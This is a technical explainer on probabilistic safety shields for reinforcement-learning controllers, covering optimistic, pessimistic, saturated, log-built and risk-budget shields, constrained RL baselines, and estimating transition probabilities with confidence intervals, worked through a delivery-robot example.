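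The theorem assumes that the controller proposes only its next choice. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) avoids the conflict by having the controller also declare how much risk it will take in each possible next state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues require the same declaration in their shield for uncertain models, so they can prove that the shield is both safe and optimal without contradicting the theorem.

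### Assuming the best or the worst about other branches

A shield without such declarations has to assume something about the branches that did not occur. Heck and colleagues define two shields that make opposite assumptions. The optimistic shield assumes that the controller would have chosen the safest actions everywhere else, and the pessimistic shield assumes that it would have chosen the most dangerous ones. (*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* uses "optimistic" differently, for a shield that assumes the most favourable transition probabilities consistent with its data.)

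The optimistic shield keeps a running total called the incurred risk:

incurred risk = Σ Pr(hk) · [Qmin(sk, dk+1) − Vmin(sk)], summed over the steps so far and the proposed one

Here sk is the state after k steps, and dk+1 is the distribution chosen there. Given the controller's choices, Pr(hk) is the probability that a run follows the observed path for its first k steps. For a distribution, Qmin is the average of the action risks. The term in square brackets is the extra risk of choosing dk+1 over the safest choice, and the factor in front scales it by how likely the run was to reach that point.

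Adding the incurred risk to the minimal risk of the start state gives the violation probability of a policy that makes the observed choices on this path and the safest choices everywhere else. The optimistic shield allows a proposal as long as this sum is at most p, or equivalently

incurred risk ≤ p − Vmin(s0)

For the pessimistic shield, let Vmax(s) be the highest violation probability that any policy can produce from s. Qmax(s, d) is the violation probability if the controller plays d in s and then behaves as dangerously as possible. The corresponding total is the incurred safety:

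incurred safety = Σ Pr(hk) · [Vmax(sk) − Qmax(sk, dk+1)], summed over the same steps

This measures how much danger the controller has already ruled out by its choices on the observed path. The pessimistic shield allows a proposal only if

incurred safety ≥ Vmax(s0) − p

Both shields depend on the whole history, but they need to store only the running total and the probability of the path so far.

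For the delivery robot with a limit of 0.2, the minimal risk at the start is 0.1, so the optimistic shield has an allowance of 0.1. The first shortcut has an action risk of 0.19, which adds 0.09 to the incurred risk, so the shield allows it. The robot then reaches the second junction with probability 0.9. The second shortcut would add 0.9 · 0.09 = 0.081, for a total of 0.171, so the shield blocks it. If the robot instead keeps to the main path at the first junction, it incurs no risk there, and the second shortcut brings the total to 0.09. The shield therefore lets the robot take either shortcut but not both.

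The pessimistic shield starts from the worst case, in which the robot takes both shortcuts and crashes with probability 0.271. It requires an incurred safety of 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071. Taking the first shortcut leaves the worst case possible, because the robot can still take the second. The incurred safety would be 0, so the shield replaces the first shortcut with the main path. The worst remaining crash probability is then 0.19, which gives an incurred safety of 0.271 − 0.19 = 0.081. This exceeds the required 0.071, so the shield allows the second shortcut. The shield therefore prevents a robot from taking only the first shortcut, even though its crash probability would be 0.19.

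The two shields also differ on a robot that tosses a fair coin at the first junction. The optimistic shield calculates an incurred risk of 0.045, half the risk of always taking the shortcut, and allows the toss. The pessimistic shield calculates an incurred safety of 0.0405, which is too low, and sends the robot down the main path.

### What each shield guarantees

The optimistic shield is fully permissive. On any path, a policy's incurred risk is at most its violation probability minus the minimal risk, so a policy within the limit never exceeds the allowance. But the shield guarantees only what Heck and colleagues call weak safety, meaning that on every path, the executed choices are consistent with some safe policy.

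That guarantee does not limit the risk of the run. In the coin-flip model, the minimal risk is 0, so the allowance is 0.5. The fatal action on the left adds 0.5 · 1 = 0.5 to the incurred risk, so the shield allows it. It allows the fatal action on the right for the same reason. The shield therefore does not change a controller that picks the fatal action on both sides, and that controller crashes with certainty.

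More branches make the failure worse. Replace the coin with a lottery of 100 equally likely outcomes, each leading to a state with its own fatal action, and lower the limit to 1%. Each fatal action adds exactly 0.01 to the incurred risk on its branch. The shield therefore allows all of them, and the crash is again certain.

The robot can create the same problem by randomising. If it tosses a fair coin at the first junction and always takes the second shortcut, it crashes with probability (0.271 + 0.19) / 2 = 0.2305. Its incurred risk when it takes the second shortcut is 0.045 + 0.45 · 0.09 = 0.0855 if it reached the second junction by the first shortcut, and 0.045 + 0.5 · 0.09 = 0.09 if it came by the main path. Both are within the allowance of 0.1, so the shield never intervenes. The example that the optimistic shield handled well had no such branching, because a robot with a fixed route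 has already crashed on the other branches and makes no choices there.

The pessimistic shield is safe for every controller, but only weakly permissive. It blocks a choice only if the choices on the path so far, including the proposed one, are consistent with some unsafe policy. In the coin-flip model, giving the fatal action any positive probability on one side is consistent with a policy that always picks the fatal action on the other side. The shield therefore allows only harmless actions, so the crash probability is 0 even though the limit is 0.5.

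Neither shield is satisfactory for a system with many random events, because most of the risk lies on branches that a single run will not visit. On those branches, both shields replace the controller's actual behaviour with an extreme guess.

### Dividing the risk between branches

A designer can do better than the pessimistic shield by deciding in advance how to divide the permitted risk between the branches. In the coin-flip model, for example, the shield can allow the fatal action on the left and block it on the right. More generally, for any c between 0 and 1, it can allow the fatal action with probability up to c on the left and up to 1 − c on the right. The crash probability is then at most 0.5 · c + 0.5 · (1 − c) = 0.5.

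Each of these shields is saturated, meaning that it is safe and no safe shield allows everything it allows and more. There are infinitely many, one for each value of c, and none is more permissive than another, so the designer has to decide which branch should get more of the risk. The safety specification does not determine this choice. It depends on the task, for example on whether the risky action is more useful on the left or on the right.

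The same choice arises for the robot that tosses a fair coin at the first junction. One saturated shield could always allow the second shortcut after the main path, but allow it with probability only up to about 0.25 after the first shortcut. Another could always allow it after the first shortcut, but with probability only up to about 0.32 after the main path. Under either shield, the worst permitted crash probability is exactly 0.2.

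Heck and colleagues proved that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and every limit. Linear programming can find one for models without loops. For models with loops, the proof uses the axiom of choice, so it does not show how to construct one.

Saturated shields also explain why the optimistic shield fails. Given the history, the optimistic shield allows exactly the choices that at least one saturated shield allows. A run can therefore combine a choice that one saturated shield allows on the left with a choice that another allows on the right, even though no safe shield allows both. The pessimistic shield allows only choices that every saturated shield allows.

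### Building a shield from logged choices

A designer rarely knows in advance which permissions will be useful, but logs of the controller's behaviour show what it tends to choose. Heck and colleagues use such logs to build a safe shield one permission at a time. They start with the baseline that allows only the safest actions, then go through the logged choices in order. For each one, the algorithm

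1. adds permission for that choice after that exact history, along with the earlier choices needed to get there;
2. computes the highest violation probability of any policy that the enlarged shield allows;
3. keeps the new permission if this probability is at most p, and otherwise discards it.

The second step works backwards from the longest histories. After each history, the controller can use any permitted choice or fall back on the safest actions, and the worst-case risk is the largest of the risks of these options. The risk of a choice is the probability-weighted average of the worst-case risks of the histories that could follow it. Where the record of permissions ends, the algorithm uses the minimal risk of the current state, because from there the shield allows only the safest actions.

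For the delivery robot, the check gives the following results.

| Logged choice | Worst-case crash probability with it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| First shortcut | 0.19 | Keep |
| Second shortcut after the first | 0.271 | Discard |
| Second shortcut after the main path | 0.19 | Keep |

Adding the last permission does not raise the worst-case risk, because the robot can use only one of the two routes and the check takes the larger of their risks. Risks do add up when the permissions apply to different outcomes of a random event. In the coin-flip model, the first fatal action in the log raises the worst-case risk from 0 to 0.5, and the second would raise it to 1, so the algorithm keeps only whichever comes first.

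The order of the log therefore matters, because a rarely useful choice that appears early can use up the allowed risk needed for a more valuable one later. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the early entries through another shield, but their algorithm does not optimise the order or compare the value of different permissions.

The resulting shield is safe after every addition, whatever the order of the log. It permits exactly the same logged choices as some saturated shield, so it never discards a logged choice that it could have safely added to the permissions it has kept. It remains restrictive about histories outside the log.

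### Why the shield must not change during a run

The same construction can begin without any logs. The first run, or episode, uses the baseline shield. After each episode, the algorithm tries to add the choices the controller proposed, and the next episode uses the enlarged shield. A risky choice that would fit within the limit is blocked the first time and allowed from the next episode on. Each episode uses a fixed safe shield, so the violation probability in each episode is at most p, even though the shield can change between episodes.

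Adding a permission as soon as the controller proposes the action, without waiting, is unsafe, as the coin-flip model shows. Suppose the coin leads left and the controller proposes the fatal action. The algorithm adds this permission to the baseline, computes a worst case of 0.5 and lets the action through. If the coin had led right, the algorithm would have started from the same baseline and let the fatal action through there too. Each enlarged shield is safe on its own, but the procedure as a whole allows a crash on both sides.

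The error is that the choice of shield depends on the coin flip. Each check treats the other side of the coin as harmless because the procedure has not added the permission for that side, but it would have added that permission if the coin had landed the other way. If the procedure updates the shield between episodes, it chooses the shield before the coin flip, so the calculation covers both outcomes.

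### How much the shields allow in practice

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on the four models from their comparison with the classical shield: a slippery grid with 15 states, a battery-management model with 797, and two drone-delivery models with 1,859 and about 87,000. They used the greedy and cautious controllers and added a third that picks uniformly among the available actions. The limits were 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 for the grid and 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2 for the other models. The *Artifact supplement for "Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs"* (2026) contains the code and the original logs.

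The table shows selected results. Each cell for a shield gives the violation probability of the shielded controller, followed by the share of the controller's actions that the shield allowed in the first 50 steps. The difference threshold limits how far the action risk may exceed the minimal risk. The shield in the last column uses only the current state. The baseline had a violation probability of 0 throughout, so its column gives only the share.

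| Model, controller | Limit | Risk without shield | Baseline | Difference threshold | Built from logs | Built from logs, memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone, greedy | 0.01 | 0.240 | 20.7% | 0.001; 21.1% | 0.010; 21.8% | 0.000; 20.8% |
| Small drone, greedy | 0.05 | 0.240 | 20.7% | 0.001; 21.1% | 0.050; 25.9% | 0.000; 20.8% |
| Small drone, greedy | 0.2 | 0.240 | 20.7% | 0.240; 100% | 0.200; 65.6% | 0.054; 23.9% |
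| Small drone, cautious | 0.2 | 0.014 | 55.4% | 0.014; 100% | 0.011; 85.5% | 0.001; 64.0% |
| Large drone, greedy | 0.2 | 0.912 | 16.0% | 0.139; 91.5% | 0.200; 74.3% | 0.000; 16.0% |
| Battery, greedy | 0.05 | 0.479 | 77.1% | 0.479; 100% | 0.050; 84.8% | 0.044; 84.4% |
| Battery, greedy | 0.2 | 0.479 | 77.1% | 0.479; 100% | 0.097; 90.8% | 0.155; 92.4% |
| Battery, random | 0.2 | 0.131 | 79.8% | 0.131; 100% | 0.006; 84.1% | 0.131; 100% |
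| Grid, greedy | 0.2 | 0.125 | 2.0% | 0.125; 73.5% | 0.125; 96.8% | 0.125; 73.5% |

The difference threshold was often all-or-nothing. For the greedy controller in the small drone model, it changed little at limits of 0.01 and 0.05, then allowed every action at 0.2, exceeding the limit. The shield built from logs used nearly the whole limit in each of these cases and never exceeded it. Its gain over the baseline depends heavily on the limit. At 0.2, it allowed about three times as many of the greedy controller's actions, but at 0.01 only one percentage point more.

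A shield with the guarantee can block actions even when the controller is already safe. The cautious drone needs no shield at a limit of 0.2, yet the shield built from logs blocked about 15% of its actions. The difference threshold would have been better here, because it allowed every action and the drone stayed within the limit. The same threshold also did better on the greedy controller in the large drone model. But the threshold rule does not guarantee such results, so a designer would have to verify each shielded controller separately.

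The pessimistic shield was of little use because, in every setting, the share of actions it allowed was within half a percentage point of the baseline's. The optimistic shield was too permissive. With the random controller on the grid and a limit of 0.05, it allowed every action, and the controller fell into the pit in 73% of simulated runs. The formula for incurred risk suggests that this happens because a controller that randomises at every step makes each path very unlikely, so even a dangerous action adds almost nothing to the total.

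The shield that starts without logs and grows between episodes allowed a share of actions close to that of the shield built from a million logged steps. For the greedy controller in the battery model, at a limit of 0.05, the first shield allowed 83.9% of actions and the second allowed 84.8%. The largest gap was for the greedy controller in the small drone model, at a limit of 0.2, where the first allowed 53.8% and the second 65.6%.

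The measured risks of these two shields are not directly comparable, because Heck and colleagues computed the risk of the shield built from logs exactly but estimated the risk of the growing shield from simulated episodes of 50 steps. In the battery model, short episodes seem to miss many failures. The optimistic shield blocked none of the greedy controller's actions there, which is equivalent to having no shield, but the simulated failure rate was about 0.165, while the computed probability of failure without a shield was 0.479. The evidence that the growing shield is safe in longer runs therefore comes from the proof rather than the simulation.

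All the shields were fast enough for many applications. Even the slowest, the growing shield in the small drone model, handled about 700 decisions a second, including simulation time. The baseline handled between 2,200 and 2,900. Longer episodes slow the growing shield down because it has to check longer histories. With episodes of 200 steps, it handled about 300 decisions a second in the same model. No shield needed more than 500 MB of additional memory. Memory use depends more on how many choices the shield has recorded than on the number of states, so the largest model did not need the most.

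These experiments measure how often a shield leaves a controller's action unchanged, not how much reward the controller earns. Allowing one important shortcut may increase reward more than allowing a hundred minor detours. The experiments also assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly.

### When the current state is enough

Shields built from logs learn slowly because a permission applies only after one exact history. A controller that reaches the same junction by a different route has to obtain the permission again. A memoryless shield avoids this by attaching each permission to a state. As before, the construction adds a permission, computes the worst-case risk, and keeps the permission if the risk is within the limit. But each check now requires a new analysis of the MDP, since a run can return to the same state and use the same permission repeatedly.

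A memoryless shield can always allow the delivery robot one of the two shortcuts, but it must fix which one in advance because the current state does not record the robot's route. The memoryless shield was also more restrictive for the greedy drone controllers. At a limit of 0.2, it allowed 23.9% of actions in the small model and 16.0% in the large one, while the shield with memory allowed 65.6% and 74.3%.

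In the battery model, memory was unnecessary. At a risk limit of 0.2, the memoryless shield allowed slightly more of the greedy controller's actions than the shield with memory did. It also allowed all actions of the cautious and random controllers, whose unshielded risks of 0.063 and 0.131 were within the limit. The shield with memory blocked 1.9% of the cautious controller's actions and 15.9% of the random controller's. It also used about 390 MB, compared with 27 MB for the memoryless shield.

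Ignoring the history also helped with the random controller in the small drone model. The shield with memory allowed 72.2% of the controller's actions, no more than the baseline, while the memoryless shield allowed 81.2% at a limit of 0.2. A random controller keeps returning to the same states but rarely repeats an exact history, so permissions tied to histories almost never apply again.

Heck and colleagues also define a compromise, the sliding-window shield, which uses only the last few steps of the history. A one-step window would be enough for the delivery robot, because at the second junction it shows whether the robot has just taken the first shortcut. The shield would not help a drone whose risky manoeuvre happened before the window began.

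## Carrying a risk budget from step to step

In the shield that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the controller specifies at every step how much risk it may still take from each state it could reach next. The shield enforces these limits for the rest of the run, so it does not have to predict what the controller would do on other branches.

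### The budget rule

The risk budget b is the violation probability still allowed for the rest of the run. It starts at the safety limit p, and the shield stores it alongside the state. In state s with budget b, the controller proposes a distribution d over the available actions and a new budget b′(s′) for every possible next state s′. The shield accepts the proposal if it meets two conditions:

Σ d(a) · P(s′ | s, a) · b′(s′) ≤ b, summed over the actions a and the next states s′

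b′(s′) ≥ Vmin(s′) for every possible next state s′

The first condition requires the average next budget not to exceed the present one. The second prevents the controller from setting a state's budget below its minimal risk, the lowest risk any policy can achieve from that state. A bad state has minimal risk 1, so its budget is always 1, which is how the average accounts for the chance of crashing in the next step.

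An acceptable proposal always exists, because the controller can take a safest action and declare the minimal risk for every next state. The average is then Vmin(s), which is at most b. When the exact minimal risk is unknown, the shield uses an upper bound on it. One more pass of value iteration must not raise this bound, because otherwise the safest action might fail the first condition. With a budget of 0, every next state must also have budget 0, and the rule reduces to the classical shield's rule.

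### Why the total risk stays within the limit

From state s with budget b, the violation probability is at most b, whichever accepted proposals the controller makes. The proof counts steps:

1. Within zero steps, a violation has occurred only if s is already bad. The budget is then 1, so the claim holds.
2. Suppose the claim holds for n steps from every state and budget. After one step from a state that is not bad, the run is in some s′ with budget b′(s′), and the risk over the next n steps is at most b′(s′). The risk over n + 1 steps is therefore at most the average of the next budgets, which the first condition limits to b.
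3. The claim holds for every n, so it also holds for a run of unlimited length.

The run starts with budget p, so its total risk is at most p. This bound doesn't depend on the controller's reward or skill, so it holds for an untrained neural network as well as for a fully trained policy.

### The delivery robot with a budget of 0.2

The table shows how the shield evaluates several proposals for the delivery robot. The budget for the last stretch is always its minimal risk, 0.1.

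| Place | Budget | Proposal | Average next budget | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First junction | 0.2 | Shortcut, declaring 0.111 for the second junction | 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.111 = 0.2 | Yes |
| Second junction | 0.111 | Shortcut | 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19 | No |
| Second junction | 0.111 | Shortcut with probability 0.12 | 0.12 · 0.19 + 0.88 · 0.1 = 0.111 | Yes |
| First junction | 0.2 | Main path, declaring 0.2 for the second junction | 0.2 | Yes |
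| Second junction | 0.2 | Shortcut | 0.19 | Yes |

If the robot takes the first shortcut, it can declare a risk of at most (0.2 − 0.1) / 0.9 ≈ 0.111 for the second junction. It then can't take the second shortcut with certainty, but it can take it with a probability of about 0.12, the most any safe policy can use there. If the robot keeps to the main path, its budget is still 0.2 at the second junction, and it can take the shortcut with certainty.

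The safe action set is therefore a set of distributions over actions. For a given declaration, this set is convex, and each of its corners mixes at most two actions.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use these corners to connect the shield to a neural network. The network outputs a preferred action, an alternative and the next budgets. If the preferred action fits the budget, the system executes it. If only the alternative fits, the system chooses randomly between them, giving the preferred action the largest permitted probability. If neither fits, it executes a weighted average of the corners. A robot whose preferred action is the second shortcut and whose alternative is the main path therefore takes that shortcut with probability 0.12.

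A poor declaration leaves part of the risk budget unused. Suppose the robot keeps to the main path but declares only 0.15 for the second junction. The shield then stops it from assigning probability 1 to the shortcut there, although doing so would have been safe. The controller therefore has to learn how much risk to declare as well as which actions to take.

### Committing to the branches not taken

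A budget shield avoids the conflict between safety and permissiveness that Heck and colleagues found in the coin-flip model. With p = 0.5, the controller declares a budget for each side before the coin lands, and the two budgets may add up to at most 1. A controller that will pick the fatal action only on the left declares 1 for the left and 0 for the right, which the shield allows. A controller that will pick it on both sides would have to declare 1 for each. The shield rejects this because the budgets add up to 2.

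The impossibility proof requires a safe and an unsafe controller that give the shield identical inputs. Here the two controllers' declarations differ before the coin lands, so the theorem does not apply.

These commitments also determine how the permitted risk is divided, which saturated shields leave to the designer. Declaring c for the left and 1 − c for the right gives the same permissions as one of the saturated shields for this model, and the learner can choose c to suit its reward.

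The shield no longer works with every controller, because some controllers, such as a hand-written planner or a network trained elsewhere, propose actions but no budgets. An engineer could supply the budgets by computing the controller's violation probability from each possible next state. For a safe policy, these probabilities meet both conditions, so the shield would leave the policy unchanged. But computing them requires analysing the controller as well as the system, while shields normally require analysing only the system.

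### The best safe policy remains available

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that, for a finite MDP with discounted rewards, the best policy under their shield earns as much as the best of all safe policies, provided the shield uses the exact minimal risk. The comparison includes safe policies that randomise and remember the whole history. At least one optimal policy under the shield is a deterministic function of the state and the budget, though the proposal it makes may be a random choice between two actions.

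If the shield uses upper bounds on the minimal risk, the best achievable reward approaches the optimum as the bounds tighten. This part of the theorem requires Slater's condition, which says that some policy has a violation probability strictly below p. The delivery robot example fails this condition when p = 0.1. Keeping to the main path is safe, but any overestimate of the minimal risk at the start exceeds the limit, so the shield cannot be built.

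Mixing can increase the average reward. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each shortcut it survives, without discounting. If it takes only the first shortcut, it earns 0.9 on average and leaves 0.01 of the permitted risk unused. Adding the second shortcut with probability 0.12 uses the remaining risk and raises the average to 1, the most any safe policy can earn.

The theorem concerns the best policy that exists under the shield. It does not guarantee that a learning algorithm will find that policy, and the budgets give the algorithm more to learn.

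### Tests on a buffer, grid worlds and Pac-Man

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained the learning algorithm PPO with and without their shield. They also compared it with two methods that learn to respect a cost limit, PPO-Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). They computed the minimal risk by interval iteration.

| Task | States in the shield's model | Risk limit | Training steps |
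|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | 25,000 |
| Coloured zones and bombs, small grid | 81 | 0.05 | 25,000 |
| Coloured zones and bombs, large grid | 900 | 0.05 | 100,000 |
| Bridge over lava, two versions | 400 | 0.01 | 200,000 |
| Pac-Man with one ghost | over 100,000 | 0.01 | 500,000 |

In media streaming, the controller refills a data buffer in fast or slow mode and loses a point whenever the buffer is empty. A violation occurs when the controller uses fast mode more than 20 times in a 40-step episode. In the grid worlds, moves sometimes go in the wrong direction, and the controller earns a point for reaching a goal without hitting a bomb or falling into lava. The Pac-Man model leaves out the coins, the same kind of safety abstraction the earlier Pac-Man shield used.

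The shielded learner stayed within the limit throughout training in every task. It reached an average reward of 1 or almost 1 in all four grid worlds. It learned slightly more slowly than PPO without a shield on most tasks, and much more slowly on the bridge tasks. There, the unshielded learner quickly found the direct route to the goal, which is too risky, while the shielded learner had to find the bridge or, in the second version, a way round the lava.

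PPO-Lagrangian and CPO seemed to learn the cost limits, but they earned much less reward than the shielded learner. Part of its advantage came from the shield having the exact transition probabilities relevant to safety, while the other two methods had to learn about danger from experience. In media streaming, 25,000 steps make only 625 episodes. A controller exactly at the limit of 0.001 would cause, on average, less than one violation across those episodes, so experience alone can hardly show whether it meets the limit. In the paper, the other two methods also have a cost limit of 0.01 for this task, ten times the shield's.

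To see whether such strict limits were the problem, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues repeated the comparison with a limit of 0.5 and three runs per setting. CPO then found roughly the right policy in media streaming and on the small bomb grid, but took much longer than the shielded learner. PPO-Lagrangian did not converge on either task. On the bridge tasks and the large bomb grid, neither method converged within a million steps.

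### Limits met after training and limits enforced during it

PPO-Lagrangian and CPO are constrained reinforcement learning methods, which maximise expected reward subject to a limit on expected cost. If the cost is 1 the first time the system reaches a bad state and 0 otherwise, the expected undiscounted cost equals the violation probability. These methods then have the same goal as the shield but provide a different guarantee.

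A Lagrangian method multiplies the cost by a number λ and subtracts the result from the reward. It raises λ while the measured cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint. The controller can exceed the limit freely while λ is too low, and λ rises only after the cost has been too high.

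The delivery robot is an extreme case. If it again earns a reward of 1 for each shortcut it survives, its best policy changes at λ = 10. The best policy takes both shortcuts when λ is below 10, with a crash probability of 0.271, and neither when λ is above 10, with a crash probability of 0.1. A learner that adapted fully to each new λ would jump between these two policies and never settle at the limit of 0.2, even if its average crash probability over training came close.

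Practical learners adapt gradually, but the oscillation is a known problem. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the multiplier's delayed response, which leads to violations at some times and excessive caution at others. It adds a penalty that reacts to a violation immediately. Other methods borrow from control engineering. The usual update of λ adds up past errors, and PID Lagrangian methods also respond to the current error and its rate of change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. Smoother training should reduce violations, but none of these methods enforces the limit in every training episode.

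CPO, from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), instead searches at each update for a better policy that satisfies the constraint and stays close to the current policy, so that data from the current policy can predict the next policy's cost. The theory limits how much an update can violate the constraint, but the practical algorithm satisfies the constraint only approximately.

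In *ProSh*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) measured costs during training on six simulated robot tasks, with three runs per method. A Lagrangian version of the learning algorithm TD3 exceeded the cost limit in all six tasks. CPO also did if the spread between runs is counted, and its costs kept fluctuating late in training. Their own method, a budget shield that learns the minimal expected cost from experience, stayed below the limit on the two running tasks and, after a few steps, on the two circling tasks. It had occasional small violations on the two navigation tasks.

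*ProSh* works without a model, but gives up the strict guarantee to do so. The expected cost can exceed the budget by up to 2 / (1 − γ) times the largest error in the learned estimates, where γ is the discount factor for costs. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 200 times the error. The optimality proof covers only deterministic environments.

The experiments included PPO-Saute, which also gives the controller a remaining budget but subtracts the costs the run has incurred. It was safe in most tasks but earned very little reward on the navigation tasks. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give a small example of why an expected budget can be less restrictive. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 0.5, and a rewarding action leads to a cost of 1. A controller can take that action half the time and still meet the limit. Any run that takes it incurs more than 0.5, so a method that counts incurred costs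 rules the action out.

### Requirements about future risk

A limit on the violation probability treats a run that narrowly escapes disaster the same as one that was never in danger. An operator may want to limit narrow escapes too, for instance because a person has to take over whenever the outlook becomes poor. Such a requirement could read:

With probability at least 0.9, the system always stays in states from which it has at least a 0.6 probability of never reaching a bad state.

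This requirement places one probability inside another. A system already in a bad state has zero probability of avoiding one, so the requirement limits the risk of reaching a bad state to 10%. Runs that pass through a state with more than a 40% risk also count toward that 10%, even if they never reach a bad state.

The product construction for sequence rules cannot mark these low-prospect states in advance, because which states qualify depends on the controller. Suppose the delivery robot must have a delivery probability of at least 0.85. At the second junction, the probability is 0.9 if the robot is going to take the main path, which meets the requirement, but only 0.81 if it is going to take the shortcut.

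Engineers write nested requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). For logics only slightly richer than PCTL, no algorithm can decide in general whether a suitable history-dependent controller exists. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) therefore defines a smaller logic, Continuing PCTL (CPCTL). Its formulas can use "and" to combine labels such as "unsafe", negated labels, and requirements of the form "with probability at least q, A holds forever, or until a moment when A and B both hold". A and B can contain further probability requirements. CPCTL can express several separate limits, such as one for collisions and another for running out of power. It has no "or" between requirements and no operator for the next step.

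Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2026), in *SC2*, built a shield for CPCTL by replacing the single budget with several counters, one for each probability requirement. Each counter stores a lower bound on the probability that the controller will meet that requirement's condition from now on. For the condition "never reach a bad state", the counter is 1 minus the risk budget. With each action, the controller declares new counters for every possible next state.

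The shield treats a requirement as met in a state only if its counter is at least the required probability. For a condition of the form "A always holds", the current counter cannot exceed the average of the declared next counters, and it must be 0 whenever the shield does not treat A as met. In the nested example, the outer counter therefore drops to 0 as soon as the inner one falls below 0.6.

Finally, some policy must be able to achieve the declared combination of counters from the next state. With one budget, the shield checks this by comparing the budget with the minimal risk. With several counters, it needs a whole region of achievable combinations for each state, because meeting one requirement can make another harder to meet. Ohlmann and colleagues compute these regions with a form of value iteration. Their method finds a suitable controller if the requirement would still be achievable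 with slightly higher probabilities. This condition is a counterpart of Slater's condition.

With these regions, the shield again guarantees safety and keeps a best safe policy available. Exploration during training needed a separate safety proof because the learner picks at random among several allowed proposals, which changes the probabilities that the inner requirements refer to. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that any such mixture still meets the declared counters.

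They tested the shield with PPO on media streaming, the large bomb grid and two sizes of Pac-Man, the larger with over 100,000 states. The requirement was the nested one above, with an outer probability of either 0.5 or 0.9. With 0.5, the overall risk can be at most 40%, not the 50% that the outer probability suggests, because the start state must itself offer a probability of at least 0.6 of avoiding bad states. They reported only the reward during training and did not compare the shield with another method, so the proof is the only support for its safety. The experiments show that learning under such a shield is feasible with two counters, but not how quickly the computation grows as a specification adds more.

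## Learning the shield's model from data

A budget shield keeps the violation probability within the limit only if its transition probabilities are correct. For most systems nobody knows these probabilities, so the designer has to estimate them from logged runs or a simulator.

Suppose the delivery robot crashes with the same unknown probability c on each shortcut and on the last stretch. A route with one shortcut then has a crash probability of 1 − (1 − c)², which is within the limit of 0.2 only if c is at most 0.1056. The simplest estimate of c is the number of crashes divided by the number of trips over these stretches. If c is really 0.12, the route's crash probability is about 0.226, but a shield that relies on the observed frequency still allows the shortcut in about a third of all datasets of 100 trips, because the robot crashes ten times or fewer in them.

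A robust shield replaces each estimated transition probability with an interval and guards against the worst value in it. The resulting model is called an interval MDP, a common kind of robust MDP. The confidence level is the probability, over the datasets that could have been collected, that every interval contains its true transition probability.

### From counts to intervals

Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest interval. If N trips include k crashes, the interval runs from k/N − η to k/N + η, with

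η = √( ln(2/τ) / (2N) )

Here τ is an upper bound on the probability that the interval misses the true value. Because N is under the square root, halving the width takes four times as many samples.

The formula uses only the number of trips, so it has to allow for the most variable case, a crash probability of one half. The Clopper-Pearson interval also uses the number of crashes. Its upper end is the value of c at which k or fewer crashes in N trips would have probability τ/2, and its lower end is the value at which k or more would. Most statistics libraries compute both ends as quantiles of a beta distribution:

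lower end = Beta⁻¹(τ/2; k, N − k + 1)

upper end = Beta⁻¹(1 − τ/2; k + 1, N − k)

If k is 0, the lower end of the interval is 0, and if k equals N, the upper end is 1. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) compared such methods and found that Clopper-Pearson intervals are especially narrow for probabilities near 0 or 1. That suits safety work, where the events that matter are usually rare. After 1,000 trips with 100 crashes, the 95% interval is 0.057 to 0.143 by Hoeffding and 0.082 to 0.120 by Clopper-Pearson. After 1,000 trips without a crash, the upper end is 0.043 by Hoeffding and 0.0037 by Clopper-Pearson.

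For the robot, suppose the observed crash frequency is 0.1 and the confidence level is 95%. The upper end of the confidence interval falls below 0.1056 after about 59,400 trips with Hoeffding's bound and about 11,700 with Clopper-Pearson. So many trips are needed because one shortcut has a risk of 0.19, just under the limit. With a limit of 0.25, about 1,600 trips would be enough with Hoeffding and about 400 with Clopper-Pearson. Even the 11,700 trips include about 1,170 crashes, so the data would have to come from a simulator or a fleet that can tolerate that many crashes.

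### Dividing the confidence over all transitions

The guarantee requires every transition's interval to contain the true probability. If each of ψ intervals misses with probability at most τ, the probability that at least one misses is at most ψ · τ. This union bound holds even if the errors depend on each other. For 95% confidence overall, the designer sets τ = 0.05/ψ.

The number of samples needed for each estimate grows slowly as the error probability is divided among more transitions, because τ enters Hoeffding's formula only through a logarithm. With 100,000 transitions instead of one, an interval of the same width takes about four times as many samples. But each state-action pair needs that many samples of its own, so the total still grows with the size of the model.

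Meggendorfer and colleagues point out several ways to split the confidence among fewer intervals. If an action has only two possible outcomes, one interval covers both, because the two probabilities add up to 1. If the robot's three risky stretches had separate unknown crash probabilities, three intervals would therefore be enough. Each stretch would then need about 77,100 trips by Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 88,200 with separate intervals for crashing and surviving. Transitions that cannot affect the result need no interval. In their experiments, using fewer and better intervals reduced the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude.

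### Transitions that never appear in the data

The robot's main path never causes a crash, but no number of safe trips can prove this. After 1,000 safe trips, a crash probability of 0.003 per trip is still consistent with the data. The shield can treat this as a small risk over a short run, but over an unlimited run such a probability can make an eventual crash almost certain. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of tossing a coin until it lands heads. If every toss so far has landed tails, nobody can tell whether the probability of ever seeing heads is 1 or 0.

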